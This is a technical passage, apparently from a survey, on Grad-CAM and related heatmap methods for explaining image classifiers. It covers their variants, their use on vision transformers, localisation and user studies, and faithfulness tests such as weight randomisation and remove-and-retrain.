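The published formula partly equalises the channels here because the example uses large gradients. Most gradients in VGG-16 are small enough that $\alpha$ stays near 1/2 and the weights keep Grad-CAM's proportions. Grad-CAM++ then differs from Grad-CAM mainly in ignoring negative gradients, and Lerma and Lucas call this simpler method Grad-CAM+.

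They also observed $\alpha$ values as low as about −1.4 million and criticised the formula as numerically unstable. These values should not affect the heatmap if the activations come after a ReLU, because the denominator can fall below 2 only where the gradient is negative, and Grad-CAM++ sets those gradients to zero.

Grad-CAM+ uses only positive gradients, so in the opening example it averages 1, 0, 0 and 0. Its heatmap is equally bright in the top left and the bottom right. It shows that the channel matters, but it also highlights the bottom right, which lowers the score.

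Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested their method, Grad-CAM++, by multiplying each picture by its heatmap, which darkens the parts with low values, and running VGG-16 on the result. On ImageNet, the probability of the predicted class fell by an average of 36.84% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% with Grad-CAM. On PASCAL VOC 2007, Grad-CAM++ again had the smaller average drop, but the probability rose above its original value more often with Grad-CAM (21.43% of images, compared with 18.96%). A heatmap that highlights more of the picture darkens less of it, so the smaller drop with Grad-CAM++ may be partly due to larger highlighted areas.

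Lerma and Lucas ran a similar test with all three methods on 4,219 images and compared the probabilities after masking. By geometric mean, the probabilities were 1.24 times as high with Grad-CAM++ as with Grad-CAM, and 1.16 times as high with Grad-CAM+. When they used gradients of the probability instead of the score, the ratios were 1.27 and 1.25. Most of the improvement in this test therefore came from dropping the negative gradients.

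### Replacing gradients with extra forward passes: Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM

A gradient measures the effect of a small change, so it can miss a channel whose effect has saturated. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM avoid this by rerunning the network with a large change for each channel. They still give each channel one weight and combine the channels as Grad-CAM does.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, use each channel as a mask on the picture. They enlarge the channel to the size of the image, rescale its values to between 0 and 1, and multiply the image by the result. Parts where the channel is strongly active stay visible and the rest fades. The channel's weight depends on the class score of this masked image:

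$$\alpha^c_k = S_c(X \circ H_k) - S_c(X_b)$$

Here $X$ is the image, $H_k$ the mask, $\circ$ pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $X_b$ a baseline image. VGG-16 has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer, so one heatmap takes 512 extra runs of the network. The masks do not depend on the class, so the same runs can provide heatmaps for every class. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists heavy computation and coarse heatmaps as disadvantages of Score-CAM. Grad-CAM's heatmaps are also coarse.

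Wang and colleagues motivate the method with an example where Grad-CAM gave three channels weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. When they used the channels as masks, the one with the highest weight raised the class score the least. The two measures rank the channels differently, but this doesn't show that the gradient is wrong. A mask tests how the part of the picture it leaves visible affects the class score, and the network can use any of its channels to process that part. If two channels are active in the same places, they produce the same mask and get the same weight, even if the network ignores one of them when calculating the class score.

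In a picture of a dog and a cat, Score-CAM's map for "tiger cat" highlighted both animals when the weights came from class scores, but separated them when the weights came from probabilities. Wang and colleagues therefore preferred probabilities, but their published algorithm uses class scores and applies a softmax across the channels. That softmax makes every weight positive, so even a channel whose mask lowers the score adds a little to the heatmap.

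Wang and colleagues report an average drop of 31.5% for Score-CAM on 2,000 ImageNet images, compared with 47.8% for Grad-CAM and 45.5% for Grad-CAM++. The Grad-CAM++ paper reported 36.84% for its own method, also with VGG-16 on ImageNet. But Wang and colleagues changed the test by removing half of the pixels, so the figures from the two papers can't be ranked together. Their test also somewhat favours Score-CAM, because it masks the image and measures the class probability, much as Score-CAM does to choose its weights.

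Ablation-CAM instead switches off one channel at a time. Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, proposed it in response to criticism of gradient-based methods. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) gives the weight as the fraction of the class score that is lost:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{S_c - S_{c,k}}{S_c}$$

$S_{c,k}$ is the score with every activation in channel $k$ set to zero. This also takes one run per channel, but only through the layers after the chosen one, so each run takes less compute than Score-CAM's. Unlike Score-CAM, this method changes the channel itself, so it measures whether the rest of the network uses that channel.

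Suppose a score is the average activation of a channel, capped at 1, and the average is 2. The gradient is zero, but switching off the channel lowers the score from 1 to 0, so Ablation-CAM detects the channel's effect. Ablation-CAM can still fail under saturation, although its inventors argue that it is immune, according to *Cluster-CAM*. If two channels both have an average of 1 and the score is the sum of these averages, capped at 1, switching off either channel leaves the score at 1, so both get a weight of zero.

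Ablation-CAM also fails in the opening example. If the score depends linearly on the channel, switching it off removes 4 points in favour and 4 points against, so the score does not change and the map is blank. The extra forward passes solve a problem with gradients, but Ablation-CAM still gives the whole channel one weight, which causes this failure.

Dividing by the class score also causes problems when the score is zero or negative. In the earlier example of a picture with a cat and a dog, the score for "cat" was exactly 0, which leaves the weights undefined. A negative score would reverse the sign of every weight, turning evidence for the class into evidence against it.

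### From a small grid back to the pixels

All these methods produce a grid that must be enlarged to cover the image. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 × 7 grid is 32 pixels wide, and the first three cells are centred at pixels 16, 48 and 80. If an object 10 pixels wide, centred on pixel 60, activates only the second cell, bilinear interpolation turns that cell into a patch that is brightest at pixel 48 and fades to zero at pixels 16 and 80. The patch is 64 pixels wide, and its centre is 12 pixels from the object's centre.

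Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, attributes the poor resolution of these maps to interpolation and mentions a remedy, CAMERAS, which combines maps at several scales. A finer map can reduce the blur, but it does not establish which pixels caused a unit to respond.

In VGG-16, a unit in the last convolutional layer has a receptive field 196 pixels wide, although its cell is only 16 pixels wide. Such a unit can depend on most of a 224-pixel image. Pixels near the centre of the field usually have more influence because more paths through the network connect them to the unit. But a unit over a dog's neck may still be responding to the dog's head.

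Convolutions can even move information sideways. A filter of width 3 with weights (1, 0, 0) copies the value on its left, which shifts a pattern one step to the right. In VGG-16's last group of convolutional layers, one step corresponds to 16 input pixels, so three such filters in sequence would shift the pattern by 48 pixels. A trained network is unlikely to consist of filters like this, but its structure does not force information to stay in place.

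*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it "a huge leap of trust" to assume that the grid corresponds to the original pixels, though it considers the correspondence roughly right because convolutional networks preserve local information. HiResCAM is guaranteed to show which cells of the last layer contributed to the score, but linking those cells to the pixels underneath still depends on this assumption.

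### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional channels after its first step. It cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. A common version, ViT-B/16, uses patches 16 pixels wide, so a 224 × 224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens of 768 numbers each. Most versions add a class token, which does not belong to any patch. In each of the blocks that follow, an attention step updates every token with information from all the others, and a small network then processes each token separately. In the original design, the classifier uses only the final class token.

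Grad-CAM requires a grid of activations. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, describe the common practice of taking the token activations at a normalisation layer in the last block and reshaping them into a spatial map. For ViT-B/16, this means leaving out the class token and arranging the 196 patch tokens row by row in a 14 × 14 grid. Each of the 768 numbers in a token then serves as a channel. The rest of the calculation is the same, and bilinear interpolation enlarges the map.

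The choice of layer matters when the classifier reads only the class token, because patch tokens cannot affect the class token after the last block's attention step. At any later layer, the gradients of the class score at all the patch tokens are therefore exactly zero.

Suppose there are four patches and a class token, and the gradient for one feature is 2 at the class token and 0 at the patches. If the class token is removed before averaging, the weight is 0 and the heatmap is blank. If it is included, the weight is 2/5 = 0.4, and the heatmap shows where the feature is active in the patches. Those activations can no longer influence the score, so the map doesn't measure what the patches contributed, even if it looks sensible. Computing Grad-CAM at a normalisation layer before the last attention step avoids this, because the patch tokens there can still affect the class token.

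Some vision transformers average the patch tokens instead of using a class token. If a single linear layer follows the average, Grad-CAM applied just before the averaging again gives the same map as CAM, apart from a constant factor and the final ReLU.

Even then, a patch token indicates location less reliably than a unit in a convolutional network does. Eshghi and colleagues point out that convolution has locality built in, whereas attention carries information over long distances. After a single attention step, a token can contain information from any part of the image. A bright cell therefore shows that the token at that position affected the score, but the token's information may have come from a patch on the other side of the image.

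Token activations also differ from those after a ReLU, where zero is the lowest value and usually means that a channel did not detect its pattern. The numbers in a normalised token can be negative, so a feature with a weight of −1 and an activation of −3 adds 3 to the heatmap. Grad-CAM's final ReLU keeps positive sums, so a cell can be bright even if no feature with a positive weight is active there.

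Many newer methods follow the attention steps instead of treating the tokens as a convolutional grid. Some trace how attention passes information from the patches to the class token, and others propagate relevance backwards through the attention layers. Eshghi and colleagues argue that attention weights alone are not enough, partly because residual connections carry information around the attention steps. For models such as CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, the heatmap also depends on the wording of the text.

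## Tests of whether heatmaps find the object and help people

If a network labels a photograph "dog", one might expect the heatmap for "dog" to highlight the dog. Researchers test this on images where people have marked the objects, and score a heatmap by how well it matches the marks. They also measure whether seeing heatmaps helps people understand a network or notice its mistakes.

### Boxes and points on photographs

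Selvaraju and colleagues tested localisation on ILSVRC-15, the 2015 version of the ImageNet localisation task. To turn a Grad-CAM heatmap into a box, they kept the pixels above 15% of the map's highest value and drew a box around the largest connected group. For example, if one row of a heatmap has the values 0.1, 0.4, 1, 0.2, 0 and 0.3, the second, third and fourth pixels pass the threshold and form one group. The sixth also passes, but the box leaves it out because it isn't connected to the others. With a threshold of 50%, the box would cover only the third pixel. A low threshold helps the box cover the whole object and not just its most distinctive part.

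An answer is correct if the class is right and the area shared by the two boxes is at least half of the area they cover together. With one guess per image, the errors on the validation set were:

| Method | Localisation error | Classification error | Wrong box despite correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on VGG-16 | 56.51% | 30.38% | 37.5% |
| Pixel gradients on VGG-16 | 61.12% | 30.38% | 44.2% |
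| c-MWP on VGG-16 | 70.92% | 30.38% | 58.2% |
| CAM on a retrained VGG-16 | 57.20% | 33.40% | 35.7% |

The c-MWP method traces a class back through the network with probabilities, as if the units in each layer were competing to account for it. The last column is calculated from the other two. Grad-CAM's network classified 69.62% of the images correctly, and for 26.13% of all images the class was right but the box was wrong.

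With one guess per image, Grad-CAM had a lower localisation error than CAM because its network classified more images correctly. Among correctly classified images, CAM placed a slightly larger share of its boxes well, although the two networks did not get exactly the same images right. With five guesses, CAM had the lower error, 45.14% against 46.41%. The results support using Grad-CAM to avoid retraining, but they don't show that its maps are more precise than CAM's.

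The comparison with pixel gradients also depends on how the boxes were drawn. The gradient boxes came from a colour segmentation step, like the one in Simonyan and colleagues' 2013 competition entry, while Grad-CAM's came from a simple threshold, so Grad-CAM's advantage of 4.61 percentage points can't be attributed to the maps alone.

The pointing game, a test introduced with c-MWP, avoids boxes. For a class present in the picture, it finds the brightest point of the heatmap and counts a hit if that point lies on an object of the class. Selvaraju and colleagues objected that the test leaves out absent classes, so a method could highlight a zebra as a bird in a picture with no bird and lose no points.

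The Grad-CAM paper changed the test to use the network's five highest-scoring classes, whether or not those objects were in the picture. A method could reject a class if its heatmap's highest value fell below a threshold, and correctly rejecting an absent class counted as a hit. The threshold requires the heatmaps' original values, because rescaling each map to between 0 and 1 would give every map the same maximum. On a GoogLeNet trained on COCO, a dataset of photographs that usually contain several objects, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%.

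The option to reject makes the test more complete but makes its score harder to interpret. If only two of the five classes are in the picture, a method that rejects all five gets three hits, or 60%, without pointing at anything. Grad-CAM's lead could come from better pointing, better rejection or both.

### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists

Localisation has more practical importance in medicine. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes the hope that heatmaps could show doctors whether a model focuses on the same areas as they do or on irrelevant ones. But experts don't agree perfectly about where a disease is, so a fair test also needs to show how well another expert would locate it.

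*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients and occlusion, with three radiologists. The radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays and marked the most representative point of each. Two other radiologists' outlines of the same findings served as the correct answers. Saporta and colleagues averaged the predictions of 30 networks and scored the heatmaps only where the prediction was correct, so classification errors did not count against the maps.

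They used two measures. The first, overlap, is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. If the heatmap's outline covers 40 pixels, the radiologists' outline covers 60, and 20 pixels are in both, the overlap is 20/80 = 0.25. The second is the hit rate from the original pointing game. The two measures can give different results. One heatmap for fluid around the lungs had an overlap of only 0.078, but its brightest point was inside the correct outline.

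Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but it still did worse than the radiologists. Its overlap with the correct outlines was on average 24.0% lower than theirs in the published study (26.6% in the preprint), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. In the preprint, Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than the radiologists' for partly collapsed lung and consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung).

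The network could classify a finding well while its heatmap located it poorly. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the network had an AUROC of 0.969. AUROC is the probability that an image with the finding gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was on the device only 35.7% of the time.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found a similar gap with networks trained at one hospital and tested at others. On 520 findings from the dataset Saporta and colleagues used, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for a ViT-B/16, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

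The results varied greatly between findings. The DenseNet's maps hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied its training images, but only 5.3% of thickened lung linings in images from Vietnam. An enlarged heart is big and always in roughly the same place, so even a coarse map can easily hit it.

Heatmaps can also be compared with where people look. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, compared Grad-CAM maps with eye-tracking data from five radiologists. By one measure, the maps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did. But this analysis did not take class into account, so it does not show that the map for a particular disease matched where radiologists looked for that disease.

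Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps for questions about photographs with maps of where people had looked to find the answers. The average rank correlation over 1,374 question-image pairs was 0.136, where 0 is chance and 1 means that both maps rank all locations in the same order. This is a weak correlation, although they called the model surprisingly good at finding the relevant regions.

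### A heatmap can miss the object and be right

Photographs of boats usually contain water, so a network may learn to recognise boats partly from the water. Suppose a network ends in global average pooling and its last layer has two positions, with a boat on the left and water on the right. The boat channel has activations of (2, 0) and the water channel (0, 2). If their weights for the class "boat" are 1 and 3, the class activation map is

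$$1 \times (2, 0) + 3 \times (0, 2) = (2, 6)$$

The brightest point is on the water, so the map counts as a miss in the pointing game. But the map is correct, because the water provided three quarters of the score. A map that highlighted the boat would have counted as a hit, but it would have misrepresented how the network reached its score.

Poor localisation can therefore mean that the network relies on something outside the object, that the heatmap method is inaccurate, or both. Saporta and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell which caused their results. Comparing several methods on one network, as in the ImageNet test, rules out the network as the cause of differences between them. But the method with the best localisation may not explain the network best, since a program that found the main object without using the network would also do well. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore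 also checked how well their maps correlated with occlusion, which does depend on the network's output.

### Do larger models give better-localised heatmaps?

Cedro and Chlebus tested whether larger networks, which often classify better, also rely more on the object itself. They compared 11 networks, from a DenseNet-121 with 6.9 million parameters to a ViT-L/16 with 302.8 million. They used pixel gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and two other methods on photographs of pets and two sets of chest X-rays. All three datasets came with masks showing the animal or the diseased area.

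One of their measures, relevance rank accuracy, takes as many of the heatmap's highest-ranked pixels as there are pixels in the mask, and gives the fraction that lie inside it. If the mask has 100 pixels and 30 of the heatmap's top 100 are inside it, the score is 0.3. A random heatmap would score about the same as the fraction of the image that the mask covers, which makes the results for Grad-CAM easier to judge:

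| Dataset | Average fraction covered by the mask | Grad-CAM's score, worst to best network | AUROC, worst to best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.313–0.458 | 0.85–1.00 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.181 | 0.195–0.349 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Collapsed-lung X-rays | 0.014 | 0.009–0.024 | 0.77–0.87 |

Even on the pets, many of the maps were only moderately better than random ones. For collapsed lungs, the maps were close to random, although the networks detected the condition fairly well.

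Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may have used cues outside the masks, and that the masks may have been too small for a fair test. A cell in a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM grid covers about 2% of the image, more than the average mask. The coarse grid can't be the only reason for the low scores, because saliency maps have a value for every pixel and also scored only 0.014 to 0.033.

In 90 statistical comparisons between networks of different sizes, the largest network was best 11 times. Smaller networks matched or beat it 31 times, and the other 48 comparisons showed no detectable difference. Most differences were small, even when statistically significant. Starting from a network already trained on other images gave better scores in only 15 of 60 comparisons.

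The Grad-CAM results for vision transformers need extra caution. Cedro and Chlebus used a normalisation layer that comes after the last attention step in the usual implementation. This is too late if the classifier reads only the class token. Chapagai and colleagues used the layer before that attention step.

### Grad-CAM's studies with people

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested whether people could tell which class an explanation was for. They chose photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 with exactly two labelled kinds of object and made an explanation for each class. They then asked 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which of the two classes each explanation depicted. The study covered 90 combinations of image and class, and each received nine answers.

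People answered correctly 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, 53.33% with deconvolution and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Deconvolution scored higher than guided backpropagation even though Selvaraju and colleagues considered its pictures less attractive. Guessing would be right about half the time, so Guided Grad-CAM helped, but people still got almost four in ten answers wrong.

This improvement is unsurprising because multiplying by the Grad-CAM map darkens one of the two objects. The study shows that people can often see which object remains, but it doesn't test whether that object was the reason for the network's score.

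In the second study, 54 workers rated which of two networks, VGG-16 or AlexNet, seemed more reliable. VGG-16 is more accurate on this dataset, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against AlexNet's 69.20. Selvaraju and colleagues used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so the workers had to judge from the explanations. The scale ran from −2 to +2, where +1 meant that VGG-16 was slightly more reliable and +2 clearly more reliable. The average rating was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with guided backpropagation.

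Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that their pictures help people to trust the better network. But the workers already showed most of this preference with guided backpropagation, which can produce sharp pictures even from an untrained network. They may just have found VGG-16's pictures neater. A test with only one pair of networks can't distinguish this from a real ability to judge reliability. A stronger test would include pairs in which the less accurate network produces the neater pictures.

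Both studies used Guided Grad-CAM, so they also leave open how useful the plain Grad-CAM heatmap is to people.

### The doctor and nurse classifier

Grad-CAM's best-known practical success involves a VGG-16 that Selvaraju and colleagues trained to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each word. The network did well on other search results but reached only 82% accuracy on the test images.

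The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender. It misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. Selvaraju and colleagues found that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Its accuracy rose to 90% on a test set they describe as more balanced. In the examples they show, the retrained network's maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and the short sleeves of nurses' uniforms.

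The heatmaps suggested that the network might be using gender, but a heatmap that is bright over the face could also mean it was using age, glasses or a surgical cap. The counts of men and women made gender a likely explanation, and the errors and the effect of rebalancing supported it.

The gain of eight percentage points is harder to interpret. The paper doesn't explicitly state that both accuracies come from the same test images, and it reports no comparison with a network retrained on other new images. Someone could also have found the imbalance by counting, without a heatmap. The case shows that Grad-CAM can help people find a real problem, but not how often it does or how often a suspicious heatmap is a false alarm.

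### Later studies with harder tasks

Later researchers compared people who saw explanations with people who did not, or asked questions whose answers they could check. The results depend strongly on the task.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether people could learn to predict a network's answers on new images. Heatmaps helped when a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, and when it identified leaves that untrained people found hard to tell apart. They did not help people understand a network's failures on ImageNet. The background is a simple cue that recurs across the husky and wolf images, so a person can learn it from a few heatmaps. The cause of an ImageNet mistake may be different each time, and a person who knows where in the image it lies may still not know what it is.

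The doctor and nurse network also relied on a cue that was visible and easy to name. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in training images and tested whether explanations would reveal them to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods were ineffective at this, especially for cues such as a blurred background, which have no distinct object to highlight. Some heatmaps also seemed to show a planted cue when the network did not rely on it. Results such as Birchfield's, where the maps highlighted a white square in the corner of the car pictures, are consistent with this because he already knew where to look.

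In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 laypeople and 11 experts to accept or reject a network's labels. Heatmaps were no more effective than similar images from the training set. When the task was to distinguish dog breeds, people with heatmaps did worse than the network alone. Automatic scores for heatmaps also poorly predicted how well people performed with them.

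*HIVE*, by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2022), tested Grad-CAM and three other kinds of explanation with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations made people trust the predictions, including wrong ones, and the explanations for right and wrong predictions were too similar for people to tell them apart. Selvaraju and colleagues' study of trust used only correct predictions, so it could not have detected this problem.

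Doctors might do better, since they know where a disease should appear. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), three radiologists looked for collapsed lungs in 160 X-rays, first with only the network's prediction and then with a heatmap as well. A few of the heatmaps were random, which helps check whether doctors rate any map as helpful. But the heatmap always came second, so a change in accuracy could be due to the second look. Chapagai and colleagues also cite a randomised study in which explanations did not protect clinicians from the harm caused by a systematically biased model.

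Their own study helps explain why, although no doctors used the maps in it. For each heatmap, they divided the fraction of its brightness that fell on the chest by the fraction of the image that the chest covered. If 80% of the brightness falls on a chest that covers half the image, the result is 1.6. They then tested whether this ratio could separate correct detections of disease from false alarms.

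For the DenseNet, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital, for both correct detections and false alarms. At the hospital that supplied the training images, the number separated the two no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.484. The network's confidence, measured by how far its score was above the threshold for reporting a disease, had an AUROC of 0.646. In the Vietnamese images, the heatmaps helped somewhat to separate correct detections from false alarms (0.618), but confidence was still better (0.685). Keeping only the more confident half of the detections there reduced the proportion of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half whose heatmaps were most concentrated on the chest reduced it to 50.3%.

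Chapagai and colleagues point out that a confident false alarm, like a correct detection, comes from strong evidence in the chest. For example, a shadow that resembles a tumour would produce a bright patch on the lung, where a doctor would expect a tumour to be.

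## Tests of whether heatmaps reflect what the model computes

A heatmap can match an object well without reflecting how the network reached its score. Researchers also test faithfulness, which Selvaraju and colleagues define as how accurately an explanation describes the function a network has learned. Nobody knows the correct heatmap for an ordinary photograph, so these tests have to be indirect. Some change the image and check whether the output changes as the map predicts, while others change the network and check whether the map changes.

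### Agreement with occlusion

Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as the reference. They covered patches of 2,510 PASCAL VOC 2007 images, measured how the network's score changed, and calculated the rank correlation between these changes and each method's heatmap:

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
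| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

All of these correlations are weak. In an image with only four patches, a heatmap that swapped the most important patch with the third most important would still have a correlation of 0.2. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is about 6% for Grad-CAM and 3% for guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues write that Grad-CAM gives high values to the patches that change the score. That claim is too strong for a correlation of 0.254, although Grad-CAM agreed with occlusion better than the earlier methods did.

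Occlusion may account for some of the mismatch with the heatmaps, because its results depend on the choice of cover and it can miss anything that appears twice in the image. Agreement with occlusion is also limited evidence that a heatmap is faithful to the network, because a program that marked the main object without using the network would probably produce maps that correlate positively with occlusion results.

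### Scrambling the weights or the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) points out that some heatmaps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. The paper proposes two tests to identify methods whose heatmaps also don't depend on the network.

The first test replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers in stages, starting at the output and working back towards the image until all the weights are random. It computes a new heatmap at each stage. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised single layers, leaving the rest of the network intact.

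The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains new networks on them. These networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. If a method gives similar maps for a network trained on shuffled labels and one trained on correct labels, its maps can't explain what the network trained on correct labels learned about the relationship between images and classes.

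They compared the maps using four measures:

- the rank correlation of the maps' values, including their signs
- the rank correlation of the absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOGs), which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of a map

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the model's weights were randomized, so Adebayo and colleagues concluded that these methods pass the test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail it, because their maps barely changed even when every layer was randomized.

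Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the plain gradient did. Measured by SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two failing methods. This may be because Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, so even quite different ones have similar local patterns. Their smoothness would also help explain why Guided Grad-CAM changed so little, even though one of the two maps it multiplies comes from Grad-CAM.

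For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Multiplying by the input explains the difference. Suppose part of a white digit on a black background has pixel values of (0, 0, 1, 1), and two random networks have different gradients there:

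| | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | (0.5, −1, −0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0, −0.8, 0.6) |
| Network 2 | (−0.7, 0.2, 0.9, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.9, −0.5) |

The products have opposite signs, but both maps show the digit if one ignores the signs. In the label test, which used a network trained on shuffled labels, Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could easily mistake such maps for genuine explanations. Guided backpropagation also still highlighted most of the digit in this test, while the gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected.

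Guided backpropagation fails because, with random weights, it approximately copies the image, as Nie and colleagues proved for a network with one convolutional layer. Adding layers makes little difference, since the backward signal that reaches the first layer still consists roughly of random numbers centred on zero.

Even without any training, a plain gradient can show an edge because of how the network is built. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network that applies a single filter and a ReLU and then adds up the results. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5, and the filter measures the rise from each pixel to the next. Only the unit that compares the third and fourth pixels is on, so the gradient marks the edge, with −1 at the third pixel, +1 at the fourth and 0 elsewhere.

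### The result depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the images in these tests make the methods hard to judge. Adebayo and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in which the digit is the only thing in the picture. The correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may do so too, so the two maps could be similar even if the method is faithful to both networks. ImageNet photographs could cause the same problem, because many show one object near the centre.

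Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which a trained network's map should differ from a random one's:

1. They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete. For complete digits, the guided backpropagation maps of the trained and random networks clearly differed.
2. They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits. One network learned to recognise the digit and another to recognise the addition, each with 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted whichever object the network's task required.
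3. They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always took the label from the same group of five classes, which included espresso but not baboon. After training, a network with an accuracy of about 77% had maps that highlighted only the espresso. The maps of a random network, and of one without this extra training, highlighted both photographs.

Plain and guided backpropagation both passed. Yona and Greenfeld compared the maps by eye on artificial tasks, but a few clear examples are enough to show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights. These examples do not show that it distinguishes between classes. In the third task, the baboon is irrelevant to every label, so guided backpropagation could highlight the espresso for all of them and still look correct.

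Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method cannot explain a network if its maps don't depend on that network. If two networks use different parts of an image, a faithful method must give them different maps. Passing is necessary in this sense, but not sufficient. For example, a program could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator and display the resulting noise as a heatmap. The noise would change completely whenever the weights changed, so the program would pass, but its bright pixels would be unrelated to what affects the score.

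### Deleting and restoring pixels

The deletion test checks whether the bright pixels matter. It removes the highest-ranked pixels first, a few at a time, and records the probability of the class after each step. The insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. Researchers usually summarise each test by the area under the probability curve. A good ranking should give a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

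Suppose an image has four regions and the classifier initially gives the class a probability of 0.9. Removing the regions in one heatmap's order lowers the probability to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, while using another heatmap's order lowers it to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The areas under the two probability curves are 0.26 and 0.51, so the first heatmap ranks the regions better by this test.

The network has probably never seen photographs with grey holes in them. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that the output may change for this reason. A drop in probability could mean that the removed pixels were evidence for the class, or just that the network handles damaged images badly.

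*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It removes the pixels ranked highest by a heatmap from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The new network has learned to deal with missing pixels, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels contained useful information. ROAR takes a lot of computation, and the paper's experiments trained five networks for each heatmap method and each percentage of pixels removed.

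A test on artificial data showed the advantage of retraining. The researchers used a deliberately bad ranking that put the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features had been removed and useful ones began to disappear.

ROAR has given poor results for some popular methods. On CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* found that removing 70% of the pixels, as ranked by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, did not reduce the accuracy of the retrained network, although removing pixels in Grad-CAM's order did. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM benefited from the smoothness of its maps. When they smoothed the maps of their own method, InputIBA, its results became similar to Grad-CAM's.

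This makes sense because neighbouring pixels are usually alike. When ROAR removes the scattered pixels that a noisy map highlights, a new network can recover much of the missing information from the pixels around them. Removing the whole patch that a smooth map highlights leaves the network fewer nearby pixels to use. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in ROAR and in a related test, ROAD. Grad-CAM's good result is therefore partly to be expected from its coarse grid, however faithful its maps are.

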